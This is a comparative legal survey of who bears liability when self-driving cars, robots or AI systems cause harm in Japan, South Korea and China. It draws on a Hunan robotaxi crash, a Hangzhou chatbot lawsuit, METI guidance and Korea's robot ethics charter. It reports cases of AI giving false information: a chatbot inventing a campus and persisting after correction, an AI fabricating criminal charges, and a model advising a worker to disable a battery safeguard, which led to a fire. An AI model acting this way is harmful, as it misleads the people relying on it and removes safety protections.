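# Liability for Autonomous Machines in Japan, South Korea and China

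## What must the law decide when an autonomous machine causes harm?

Liability law for autonomous machines determines who is responsible for the harm when a self-driving car, a robot or an AI model does something that no person decided on at that moment. Japan, South Korea and China mostly apply their existing rules on human drivers, ordinary goods and negligence. Newer AI statutes, court documents and official guidelines now supplement those rules, but their legal force varies widely. Two events in China in 2025, a robotaxi crash and a chatbot's false answer, illustrate the kinds of questions the law must settle.

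On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians at a crossing in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. Police and passers-by lifted the car to free one of them, and both were treated in intensive care, according to The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*. In Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025), an industry insider called it possibly the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury. The operator was Hello, a company better known for shared bicycles. It had entered the robotaxi business only that June and had bought vehicles from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that the causes were a road left slick by street cleaning and Hello's hurry. The police collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests of the car. The service had not resumed when the AI Incident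 Database added the crash as *Incident 1538* in June 2026.

The chatbot case began in June 2025, when a user surnamed Liang asked about admissions at a university. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist, repeated the error when Liang objected, and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's own admissions information, the chatbot suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot there for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the court held that an AI has no legal personality, so its "promise" bound nobody. The court also held that the company had taken reasonable care and that Liang had shown no actual loss.

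Asking who is responsible raises four questions. One is who pays the victim first. Speed matters to the Zhuzhou pedestrians because hospital bills arrive long before engineers finish reading the logs. You Yunting, a partner at a Shanghai law firm, told Zhou and Lin, in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, that the operating platform would be liable if the vehicle was found to be at fault. Another question is who bears the cost in the end. If the error lay in software or a sensor that Hello had bought, Hello might pay the pedestrians and then try to recover the money from its supplier.

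The law must also decide who has to prove what, and this often decides the case. Liang had to prove that the company had been careless and that its carelessness had caused a loss, and could prove neither. Finally, the law must decide whether the state should punish the wrongdoer through prosecution, a fine or the loss of a licence. These punishments do not compensate the victim.

A legal system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, it could compensate every pedestrian within weeks from car owners' insurance premiums, while the manufacturer of a faulty braking system pays nothing.

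### The kinds of liability

Under fault liability, also called negligence, the injured person gets compensation only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For example, a warehouse company is at fault if staff report that a robot no longer stops for people, the company keeps it running, and it hits someone.

Presumed fault keeps the same standard but shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, who is treated as careless unless it proves otherwise. In *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, the law professor Zhu (2026) argues for this rule where a company that processes personal information runs an AI that gives out false information about someone. The company would have to show what care it took.

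Strict liability applies regardless of how much care was taken. If a country imposed it on robotaxi operators, an operator would have to compensate a pedestrian its car hit even if its engineers had taken every reasonable precaution. Japanese and South Korean law come close to this with vehicle-keeper liability, which falls on the person who controls a vehicle's use and benefits from it.

Product liability makes a manufacturer answer for harm caused by a defect in its product, even without proof of carelessness. If a care robot drops a patient because of a badly designed joint, the patient can claim from the company that made the robot. According to the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the patient must still prove, among other things, that the product had a defect (it lacked the safety it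 should normally have), that there was damage to life, body or property, and that the defect caused the damage. How much safety a product should have is open to argument, and in a dispute over design, this question can be close to asking whether the designers took care.

Compulsory insurance and recourse also affect who pays. Compulsory insurance requires an owner or operator to hold a policy that compensates victims. A car's insurer, for example, pays an injured pedestrian's hospital bill, up to a limit, even if the owner cannot pay. All three countries require such insurance for motor vehicles. Recourse is the right of whoever has paid the victim to recover the money from another responsible party, as when the insurer sues the manufacturer of a faulty brake. The difficult task of proving the defect then falls to the insurer, which has lawyers and a budget, rather than to the injured person.

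### Why autonomy strains them

Negligence law developed around human decision-makers. According to METI, a defendant is negligent if it could have foreseen the damage and violated a duty to avoid it. This test still works well enough where a person makes the last decision. METI cites a 2018 Fukushima District Court judgment in which a driver followed a car navigation system into a narrow road and scratched the car on trees growing into the road. The claim against the manufacturers failed because the driver could see the road and should have relied on what they saw rather than on the route guidance.

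Without a driver, there is no human judgement to examine at the moment of harm. A court must instead examine how engineers designed, tested and released the system, and decide how precisely they needed to foresee the accident. The outcome depends largely on how specifically the court describes what happened. Nobody at Hello or Baidu could have predicted harm to those two pedestrians, but anyone in the business could have predicted that a robotaxi would one day be driving on a wet road near a crossing.

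For criminal negligence, Zhou (2026), in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, would require foresight of a low-grade danger that is hard to specify, a standard between fairly specific foresight and mere unease. Negligence would then depend mainly on whether designers and manufacturers could control the risk and had a reasonable plan for it, given the technology of the time.

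Unpredictability can persuade a court to apply fault liability instead of strict liability, and can then serve as a defence under the fault rule. The Hangzhou court gave the provider's limited ability to foresee and control what its model generates as one reason for choosing fault liability. This is not the court's best reason, because strict liability is meant for harm that ordinary care cannot prevent. Its observation that text is not usually highly dangerous in itself seems stronger, at least for a chatbot that answers questions about university admissions. A provider can still be liable under a fault rule. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026) discusses the Hangzhou case alongside another in which the provider was held liable after its AI made up criminal charges.

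A more practical problem is that the companies the victim wants to sue usually hold the logs, sensor recordings and test results that might explain a crash. You Yunting thought that technology suppliers could face claims if they knowingly deployed defective systems, but added that proving this would require internal data that outsiders can rarely get. The police in Zhuzhou could collect evidence from Hello and have the car tested, but an injured pedestrian can't do either.

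Li Jian, a senior judge at China's Supreme People's Court, has acknowledged the same imbalance in copyright disputes. Liu (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that Li said others cannot obtain the evidence about how a model works, so a developer who denies infringement must produce the facts about its training data, training process and operation. Li was speaking only of copyright, so an injured pedestrian cannot assume the same help.

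Several firms may also be involved with one machine. Hello's robotaxi business involved a joint company with outside investors, vehicles from Baidu, a remote operations centre, and agreements with chip and sensor suppliers. At a seminar in South Korea's National Assembly building in August 2026, Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the Korea Road Traffic Authority, gave a longer list of parties whose conduct might need checking after a crash, including the driver, the operator, the manufacturer, the system's supplier, the safety manager, the remote assistant and the maintenance firm (Seol 2026, *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?*). Kim proposed asking what role, powers and duties each party had, and whether it carried them out, rather than asking who drove.

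That is a sensible way to divide blame, but it is slow, and the victim has to wait for the result. The older remedy is joint liability, under which each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole sum and the wrongdoers settle their shares among themselves afterwards. China's Supreme People's Court has taken a related approach to cars. When a defect and a driver's error together cause an accident, the victim can claim against the driver and the manufacturer or seller at the same time, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*.

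Software may not count as a product. METI explains that Japanese product liability covers only movable things, so it applies to a robot containing AI but not to the AI by itself. The Hangzhou court treated the chatbot in its case as a service, partly because such a service has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard to test it against. Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) describes a similar division in the Supreme People's Court's policy, which applies product liability to physical AI products such as self-driving cars but treats generative AI, whose output is information, differently. The European Union, by contrast, included software in its revised Product Liability Directive.

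Under this division, the same model could misread a situation in a delivery robot and on a screen, and oddly, the people harmed would have to prove different things. A person hit by the robot may need to prove only a defect, while a person who acts on the screen's advice has to prove carelessness. One can defend the difference on the ground that robots can physically injure people and text usually does not. That defence is weaker when someone relies on a chatbot about a medicine, because wrong advice can then cause physical injury too.

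### The levels of driving automation

For cars, liability depends largely on whether the human or the system was driving. The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
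| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions, such as a traffic jam | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, as in a local driverless taxi | Need not take over |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Need not take over |

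The most important boundary for liability is between Level 2 and Level 3. Functions up to Level 2 are driver assistance, and functions from Level 3 up are automated driving. According to the chart that SAE (2021) issued with the standard, "you are driving" when the lower features are on, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, but you are not driving when the higher ones are on, even if you are in the driver's seat. The level depends on the role that the designers assign to the human, whatever the human actually does. A person who stops watching the road at Level 2 is therefore still the driver and is negligent. China's Supreme People's Court took this view in guiding cases on criminal liability in February 2026. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that drivers remain fully responsible for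 safe driving after they switch on assisted driving.

Liability is hardest to judge at Level 3, because responsibility passes between the system and the human during the trip. In *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, the US law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that if the system asks the human to take over too late, or the human does not respond, both the manufacturer and the "driver" may face claims. The firm adds that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for this reason. Level 4 mostly removes the handover problem, but also the human driver, whom traffic law has usually held responsible.

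An automation level describes the feature in use, not the car. The same car can be at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a motorway jam ten minutes later. After a crash, someone therefore has to establish which feature was on, and the car's data is likely to contain that record.

SAE's levels do not settle liability by themselves either. *Automated Driving*, an older summary of the standard, calls them "technical rather than legal", and only a legislature or a court can attach legal consequences to them. China's government proposed a step toward this in August 2026 by submitting a draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law that defines "autonomous driving" and "assisted driving" separately, according to Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026).

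### Statutes, court policy and soft law

The three legal systems have similar basic rules. Each has a civil code with a general rule of fault liability, and each has separate rules on product liability. Japan and South Korea each have a product liability act, while China's rules are in its Civil Code and Product Quality Law. These statutes bind companies, victims and courts, and a judge must apply them even if he or she thinks they are out of date for robots. A draft such as China's traffic amendment binds nobody until the legislature adopts it, though it may show where the law is heading.

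China's Supreme People's Court issues texts to guide the lower courts, which the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2025) sorts into formal judicial interpretations, policy documents and typical cases. On 7 September 2026 the Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes, the SPC Opinions. In *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the Court noted that China had no dedicated AI law and said it was drawing on existing statutes. The lawyer Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classes the Opinions as a policy document, not a judicial interpretation. They guide courts in applying existing law without creating new law, though Zhao says they have significant practical authority. A company would be unwise to treat them as mere advice, because the judge who hears its case will probably follow them.

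Japan relies heavily on soft law, meaning guidelines, charters and standards that are not legally binding but may shape what courts and officials expect. Its AI Guidelines for Business carry no legal force or penalties, yet they increasingly serve as a de facto standard, as the law firm Kitahama Partners notes in *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026). METI's guidance on civil liability is also soft law, and the ministry warns that courts may not adopt its views.

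Such texts can still affect a judgment, mainly through the idea of reasonable care. METI says that whether a company followed the AI Guidelines does not by itself determine whether it was negligent. But if a company analysed its risks as the guidelines suggest and missed an unusual one, its efforts would count as evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, that evidence would help the company little, because it would have to pay the victim even if it had been careful.

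## What became of South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter?

South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter was an early attempt at soft law for autonomous machines. The commerce ministry announced it in 2007 as guidance for robot makers, users and the robots themselves. A team wrote a draft that year, and in 2008 the legislature empowered the government to adopt a final charter, but the government does not appear to have adopted one. A 2017 bill revived the idea that a machine could have duties of its own, and Korea's later AI standards continued the ethical guidance for makers and users.

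### The 2007 project

In March 2007 the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy planned to finish the charter within the year. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reported that the charter would cover the ethical limits of robotics, the ethics of users, and the alteration and destruction of robots. The ministry expected service robots to become part of daily life and wanted Korean companies to sell them. The government aimed for 15% of the world robot market by 2013, according to Journal of Korean Electronics' *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (2007). Sim Hag-Bong, who directed the ministry's robot division, told the news agency AFP that the charter reflected a determination "to secure the upper hand in the field of service robots" (published in Dawn as *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer*).

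Reports differ on who wrote the charter. The Future of Things' *South Korea Drafting Robotic Laws* (2007) listed five drafters, including futurists and a science fiction writer. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. Twelve is the better-supported number, because AFP also gave it and named the team's head, Kim Dae-Won, a professor at Myongji University. The group of five may have been an earlier one. The expected release date also changed. In May, Reuters expected the charter to appear online in early June and later in elementary school textbooks, but by August AFP reported that it would be released by the end of the year.

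The plans combined practical rules with more speculative ones. Kim's team wanted to keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data robots collect, and make each robot identifiable and traceable. National Geographic News' *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) adds that the charter would include ethical standards for makers to program into the machines. The charter was also supposed to protect robots from people. Kim Jong-Hwan, a Korean roboticist, argued in The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots* that robots would one day have motivation and emotion, and that people should treat them like pets.

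Liability came up mainly as a reason to exclude military robots, the machines that could do the most harm. Kim Dae-Won told AFP that they would need separate rules because the question of legal liability might create a hurdle for manufacturers. The year before, South Korea had unveiled one such robot, a sentry with a machine gun for its northern border.

Min Young-Gi, a manager at the manufacturers' association, had a different complaint. Min did not oppose a charter but told AFP that companies needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". The ministry's 2007 draft suggests that Min had a point. *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안* (Ju 2011), a study of robot safety by a professor of police and security studies, sets out the draft's seven chapters.

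| Chapter | Main content |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Affirm human-centred ethics so that people and robots can prosper together |
| 2. Common principles | People and robots respect the dignity of life, and the ethics of information and engineering |
| 3. Human ethics | People make and use robots with good judgement |
| 4. Robot ethics | Robots obey people as friends, helpers and partners, and do not injure them |
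| 5. Manufacturer ethics | Manufacturers build robots that protect human dignity, and have duties on recycling and data protection |
| 6. User ethics | Users respect robots as friends, and do not abuse or illegally modify them |
| 7. Implementation | National and local government take effective measures |

Ju's summary of the draft includes data protection but not traceability. Of the early proposals, traceability would probably have helped victims most, because a pedestrian knocked down by a robot has to find out whose robot it was before claiming compensation. None of the seven chapters, as Ju summarises them, deals with compensation.

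### Why Asimov's laws cannot allocate liability

According to most reports, the charter was expected to follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented in the 1940s. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. The laws would have appealed to a ministry that wanted families to buy robots, because they are short and famous and put human safety first.

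The ministry had spoken of an ethical guideline for "the robots themselves", a phrase the Canadian law professor Kerr found odd in *Minding The Machines* (2007). Kerr argued that Asimov's laws are about robots but not for them, because they are meant to constrain the people who build the machines. That seems right, but the laws don't identify which people. If a care robot drops a patient, the first law has been broken, but it gives no way to decide whether the company that made the joint, the one that wrote the software, the hospital that skipped the maintenance or the nurse who gave the order is responsible.

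The laws also do not set a standard of liability. If "may not injure" is read as a duty on the manufacturer, it could mean strict liability or fault liability. A careful company whose robot hurts someone would be liable under the first but not the second. If the phrase is read as a duty on the robot, the victim cannot collect compensation, because the robot has no assets.

Accidents from the period show how little the laws would have helped. Industrial robots killed 11 workers in South Korea between 2002 and 2009, according to official figures that Ju collected. In a typical case, a car part got stuck, a worker entered the robot's operating area to free the part while the machine was running, and the arm crushed the worker. The causes were mostly missing fences and safety mats, machines left switched on during repairs, and workers' own mistakes. A court deciding such a case would need to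 know who should have put up the fence or cut the power.

The laws become more useful when engineers translate them into requirements. Drawing on work by the Korean standards agency, Ju links the first law to collision prevention, safe speeds, and shapes without sharp edges or gaps that trap people. The second law becomes an emergency stop that takes priority over other functions, and the third becomes resistance to falls and unauthorised users. A court can check whether a robot had a working emergency stop without settling whether a robot can tell right from wrong using only the ethical code that people put into it. *포스트휴먼 시대의 로봇과 인간의 윤리* (You and Cho, 2018) starts from the latter question.

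### A power that the government did not use

The legislature took up the charter in March 2008, in the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, usually called the Intelligent Robots Act. The Act is binding, but its purpose is to promote the robot industry. It provided for five-year plans, robot investment companies and a kind of robot theme park called a "robotland". Article 2 defines the charter as a code of conduct for the people who develop, manufacture and use intelligent robots. The 2007 draft had included a chapter for the robots themselves, but the charter as defined in the Act no longer addresses them.

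Under Article 18, the government "may" enact and promulgate the charter but does not have to. Oddly, Article 5 still requires every five-year plan to cover how the charter is put into practice. Article 18 gives an injured person no right to compensation and sets no penalty for a company that ignores the charter.

Also in 2008, the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, which had taken over the project, held a workshop on robot ethics in Seoul. The participants agreed that the subject was important but did not agree on basic questions, such as whether a robot was simply a machine or a new species, whether it could be a moral being, and how a charter would fit with other human norms and with different religions and cultures. They concluded that expert research and social agreement had to come first, and the government put the charter off to the medium or long term.

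The best evidence that the charter remained a draft is that Ju was still calling for the government to enact it in 2011. The later evidence is weaker. The PhilArchive entry for *Robot Ethics vs. Robot Law* lists a 2017 Korean article on why a robot ethics charter is necessary and what it should contain, an unlikely topic if one had been in force for years. Article 18 was still in the Act after the October 2025 amendment (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025), but it would probably have stayed even if the government had used it. The enforcement decree still had articles on the charter's content and on a robot ethics advisory committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024).

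The decree also provides a test for the "final" charters that circulate online. When Ju wrote, it required the minister to consult other agencies and robotics organisations, and then publish an adopted charter without delay. A genuine final version should therefore have an official Korean original, but none is known. The best-known English text, headed "South Korean Robot Ethics Charter 2012", includes rights for robots and appears to come from a personal blog. Without an official original, there is no basis for citing it as Korean law, or even as soft law that the government adopted.

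### Should a robot be able to pay?

In July 2017, the lawmaker Park Young-sun introduced a bill in the National Assembly for a basic law on robots. It would have required the state to prepare policies on giving robots the status of "electronic persons" with particular rights and duties, and on liability and compensation for the harm they cause. The bill itself would not have made any robot a person. It lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2020.

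The European Parliament had raised the same idea in February 2017, in a non-binding resolution that asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots electronic personality in the long run. The Commission did not propose it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

Legal personhood in this debate does not depend on whether robots have feelings. A company has no feelings, but the law treats it as a person that can own property, make contracts and be sued. Kim Jong-Hwan's comparison with pets is about how people should treat robots, which is a separate question. The law can forbid cruelty to animals without making the animals pay for the damage they do.

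The practical argument for personhood is that a person hurt by a robot wouldn't have to work out which of the several companies behind it had made the mistake. The law could require every advanced robot to be registered and to have its own fund, paid for by its maker or owner. The injured person could then claim against the robot and collect from the fund, and the designer, software supplier and operator could argue later about who should bear the loss. A supporter could also argue that treating a robot as a legal person is no stranger than treating a company as one, which was once new too.

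The fund may be too small, and the robot's liability may replace its maker's. If a robot with a fund of 50 million won caused an injury that cost 300 million, the victim would bear the remaining 250 million. The maker would also have less reason to make the robot safe. If the chance of that injury were 1%, a maker liable for all of it would expect to pay 3 million won per robot, so it would spend 2 million on a repair that removed the danger. A maker that could lose only the fund would expect to pay 500,000 won, so it would save money by leaving the robot dangerous.

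Supporters of robot personhood can answer that the law should require a larger fund, or insurance that covers the likely harm. It could also let victims sue the maker as well as the robot. Those changes would meet much of the objection, but they would also remove most of the reason for personhood. Even without it, compulsory insurance can pay victims quickly, and joint liability can spare them from having to work out which company was at fault. Personhood would not settle the standard of liability either. A court would still have to decide whether the robot pays for every injury or only when it performs worse than it should, and "reasonable care" has no obvious meaning for a robot.

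Korean law has since taken the more ordinary route for at least some robots, with insurance and safety certification for those that travel outdoors.

### From robot ethics to AI ethics

Later Korean codes covered AI in general, not only robots. On 23 December 2020 the government issued national AI ethics standards with "humanity" as their highest value (Han, *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*). The standards set out three principles (human dignity, the social public good and technological purposefulness) and ten requirements for developing and using AI. In 2023 the Korean standards agency added a checklist of ethical issues for developers, providers and users to consider. *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* (Lee, 2023) called it the first national standard on the subject.

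The newest text, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (South Korea's government ministries, 2026), dates from 21 August 2026 and sets out three values and seven principles under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI statute. The ministries state that the principles have no legal force and do not replace legislation. The principles apply to "AI actors", meaning individuals and organisations, and users should not shift their responsibility onto the AI. The new text has no equivalent to the 2007 draft's chapter of duties for an obedient robot.

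The new principles also deal with harm more directly than the old draft did. Under the accountability principle, AI actors should establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and ensure that victims get real redress. The explanatory notes advise providers to record important decisions and changes, and to give victims a quick way to ask for help. These records could be evidence of what a company knew about a fault. But if a provider ignores the advice, a victim cannot sue for breach of the principles and has to bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product.

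In a negligence claim, the principles may help to show what reasonable care required. Suppose a hospital robot injures a patient after a software update, and its provider kept no record of the change. The patient's lawyer could argue that a careful company would have followed the government's advice. The provider could answer that the advice was voluntary and, according to the notes, should not be read as creating new duties. A judge could accept that answer and still treat the advice as evidence of good practice, especially if most competitors followed it. Companies can also cite their own compliance, as METI expects in Japan. The patient must still prove that the missing record contributed to the injury.

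Precise documents are better evidence than general ones. Korea has had national safety standards for service robots since 2006, and an expert can test whether a robot meets a requirement on electrical safety or dangerous gaps. It is much harder to test whether a manufacturer "protected human dignity", as the 2007 draft would have required.

An ethics code can also affect liability by influencing later legislation. At a seminar on the 2026 draft, Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, objected to including the disclosure of training data under the transparency principle. According to Money Today (2026), Kim worried that a non-binding text could influence lawmakers, who had not yet settled the issue. The transparency principle that the ministries issued a week later does not mention training data.

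## Who pays for harm by AI under Japanese law?

Japan has no special statute on liability for AI. A person harmed by an AI system can claim under the Civil Code by proving carelessness, or under the Product Liability Act of 1994 by proving that a physical product was defective. Vehicle-keeper liability covers road injuries. In April 2026 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published guidance on how courts could apply these older rules to AI. Where a person makes the final decision, METI mostly expects the business that used the AI to pay. Where a business reasonably leaves the decision to the AI, nobody may have been careless, and the victim would then have to prove that a product was defective.

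### Fault and employer liability

Article 709 of the Civil Code sets the general rule of fault liability. The victim must prove that the defendant was negligent, that this infringed a protected interest such as the victim's body or property, and that damage followed. The care required depends on the size of the danger, the importance of the interest at stake and what a reasonable person in the same job would do. A lawyer must therefore be as careful as a competent lawyer, not just as careful as an ordinary person doing their best.

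Suing an individual employee rarely brings in much money. Monolith Law Office explains that, under article 715, an employer is liable for damage that an employee causes to others while doing the employer's business. An employer can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with reasonable care, but courts seldom accept this defence.

A hypothetical case in METI's guidance combines the two articles. A haulage company's AI plans the day's routes and sends a large lorry down a narrow, bad road. The driver hesitates but goes ahead because the schedule is tight and late deliveries carry penalties. The lorry runs off the road and a customer suffers a loss. METI thinks the driver was probably negligent, because a large lorry obviously does not fit on a narrow road, and the company pays as the employer. The AI's developer is unlikely to be liable, because it had explained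 that drivers must check the road themselves. If the company had ordered its drivers always to follow the AI, the managers who gave that order could be negligent too.

Article 719 makes wrongdoers who together cause damage jointly liable, along with anyone who helps another person commit the wrong. The rule on helpers matters for AI developers because other people may misuse their tools.

### Software inside a product

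Japanese Law Translation's *Product Liability Act* (1994) defines a product as "movables which are manufactured or processed". The manufacturer, a business that imports the product, and a company that puts its own name on it as the maker are all liable. Because importers are liable, someone injured by a foreign robot can sue a company in Japan.

Japan's Product Liability Act covers only movables, which must be tangible under Japanese law, so software alone falls outside it. If a program makes a robot run into someone, the victim can sue over the robot without showing that the program is a product.

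METI extends this reasoning to a case in which a warehouse robot includes a language model that diagnoses faults. The robot's battery overheats and the robot blocks charging. The model attributes the alarm to a faulty temperature sensor and recommends switching off the safeguard. A worker does so, the battery catches fire, and the fire spreads to the warehouse company's cargo. METI considers that product liability can apply even if the model runs on a distant server, because the manufacturer supplied it as part of the robot and its advice appears on the robot's screen. If an unrelated company offered the warehouse the same model through a web browser, the model would probably fall outside the Act because it would be less closely tied to the robot.

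The warehouse company could claim for its cargo because the Japanese Act also protects business property, as Matsumoto Tsuneo, an emeritus professor at Hitotsubashi University, noted in slides published by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2025). The company would probably not recover everything. METI expects a court to consider reducing the award because the company had not trained its workers to question dangerous advice from an AI.

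### What makes a machine defective

Under article 2, the safety that a product should normally have depends on its characteristics, its foreseeable use, the time when the manufacturer delivered it and other circumstances. Lawyers usually distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from the design, from a design defect and from a failure to give proper warnings. Every copy of a program is the same, so software disputes are mostly about design and warnings.

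It is hard to say how much safety is normal for a machine that chooses its own movements. One approach is to compare its overall accident rate with that of human operators. Another is to ask whether a human driver would have avoided the particular accident. METI uses both as evidence but treats neither as decisive. It puts most weight on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen another design that would have prevented the accident.

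METI applies this to the example of a 300-kilogram warehouse robot that carries goods at walking pace and hits a worker. In one version, a bug makes the robot underestimate its stopping distance. METI thinks a court would probably find a design defect, even if accidents in that warehouse had become rarer since the robots arrived, because the bug disabled a basic safety function and the warehouse could not have guarded against it. In another, the warehouse company ignores instructions to clean the sensors, which makes it the more likely defendant, provided the robot had some way of warning about a dirty sensor. In the last version, a worker carries a stepladder sideways, the image-recognition AI does not recognise the unusual shape as a person, and the worker steps in front of the robot too late for its emergency stop to prevent a collision. METI considers a defect unlikely because the manufacturer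 had warned of this weakness and had not relied on the AI alone to prevent collisions.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability under the development-risk defence in article 4 by proving that nobody could have detected the defect given the state of scientific or technical knowledge at delivery. This includes everything that society objectively knew, so it does not help a company that its own engineers were unaware. No Japanese court had accepted the defence when METI wrote its guidance, but METI thinks AI might produce the first case. The main question is how specific the unknown thing must be. The defence is more convincing if researchers had not yet found that kind of failure than if nobody knew that the model would fail in the exact situation of the accident. Engineers already know that image recognition fails on unusual shapes, and if ignorance of the exact situation were enough, the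 defence would cover most accidents with machine learning.

Updates cause a further difficulty because, under the Act, whether a product is defective depends on its condition on the day of delivery. METI's study group split on cases where the robot was safe when it arrived and a later update introduced the bug. Some members would find a defect only if the robot already needed fixing when it was delivered, so the worker would usually have to prove negligence. Others would treat an update by the manufacturer as something like a new delivery, at least for products that everyone expects to be updated. This second view suits the way companies now sell machines, but it stretches the meaning of "delivery".

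The Act allows five years to claim for personal injury and three years for other damage, starting when the person learns of the damage and who is liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's delivery, regardless of when the person learns this.

### METI's two kinds of AI

METI prepared the guidance with a study group under Otsuka Tadashi, a law professor at Waseda University, and took public comments for about a month. In its announcement of 9 April 2026, METI said companies were hesitating to develop or adopt AI because too few court decisions showed who would be liable. The guidance is soft law that interprets existing statutes and creates no new rules. It leaves out some common arrangements, including open-source AI and cases where the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies.

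Its main idea is to divide AI by how people use it. Assistive AI supports a person who makes the final decision. Substitutive AI replaces that decision, and its users are meant to rely on it. METI thinks most AI is still assistive.

| | Assistive AI | Substitutive AI |
|---|---|---|
| The business user's duty | Decide as carefully as it would have to without AI | Build a suitable work process around the AI and run it with as little risk as reasonably possible |
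| Checking each output | Usually expected | Not required if the process is sound |
| The developer's or provider's duty | Mainly to explain limits and risks, and sometimes to design against risks the user cannot easily control | To design for safety without a human check, maintain that safety, and explain where people should still step in |

Using assistive AI neither raises nor lowers the standard of care. METI gives the example of a lawyer who relies on an AI's summary of the case law, refuses to consider settling, and loses because several of the precedents did not exist. Any competent lawyer would have checked them, so the lawyer is probably liable to the client. The companies behind the AI are probably not liable if they clearly explained its limits.

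A member of the study group objected that people pay less attention when they work with a very capable AI, so it may be unrealistic to blame a professional for missing one error. A better test of care might be whether the professional chose sensible ways of using the AI. METI records the objection without adopting it. The objection has some force, because a rule that assumes constant human attention may leave the human to blame without making the work safer. But the client in this case did not choose the AI, and a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a precedent exists.

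For substitutive AI, METI draws on two Supreme Court decisions about cash machines. In 1993 the Court held that a bank could generally rely on its terms and conditions when someone withdrew another person's money with the genuine card and the correct PIN. In 2003 it added that a bank must take care over the whole system to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. Because no clerk examines a cash machine withdrawal, the bank has to exercise that care in how it sets up and runs the system. METI applies the same reasoning to a business that uses substitutive AI.

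The analogy with the cash-machine cases is helpful but imperfect. Those cases concerned whether a bank had validly paid out the money of a customer who had a contract with it. A warehouse worker or a passer-by has made no such agreement and may suffer much worse harm than losing money.

A business belongs in the second column only if it needs to leave the decision to the AI, for example because people could not handle the volume or the speed. Dismissing its human checkers is not enough. The AI must also be accurate and safe enough, which for now means at least as good as a reasonable person doing the same work. METI looks at the process as a whole, so a weaker AI can qualify if people handle the cases it does badly. As better systems spread, the standard may become other AI systems instead of a human worker.

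### The image generator

METI's case on image generation has three versions, and the result depends on what each company knew and intended. A clothing company uses an image generator to make an online advertisement, and the person in the picture looks almost exactly like V, a celebrity known across Japan. V claims that the company has infringed the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a famous person's likeness. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that using a likeness without permission, for example in an advertisement, is unlawful if the main purpose is to exploit its power to attract customers.

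METI classes the image generator as assistive because a person should check its pictures before publishing them. In the first version, the employee who chose the picture did not notice the resemblance and had not typed in any celebrity's name. This probably does not prevent an infringement, because courts infer the purpose mainly from outward facts, and this was the main picture in an advertisement. V must also show negligence, and METI thinks V would probably succeed because a simple check would have revealed such a famous face. The employee would therefore be liable under article 709 and the clothing company under article 715. The claim might fail if the picture had resembled someone famous only in one region and a reasonable check would not have found the resemblance.

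The developer is unlikely to be liable in this version. It could be liable for helping the clothing company, but courts have generally applied that rule where the person who received the help acted on purpose.

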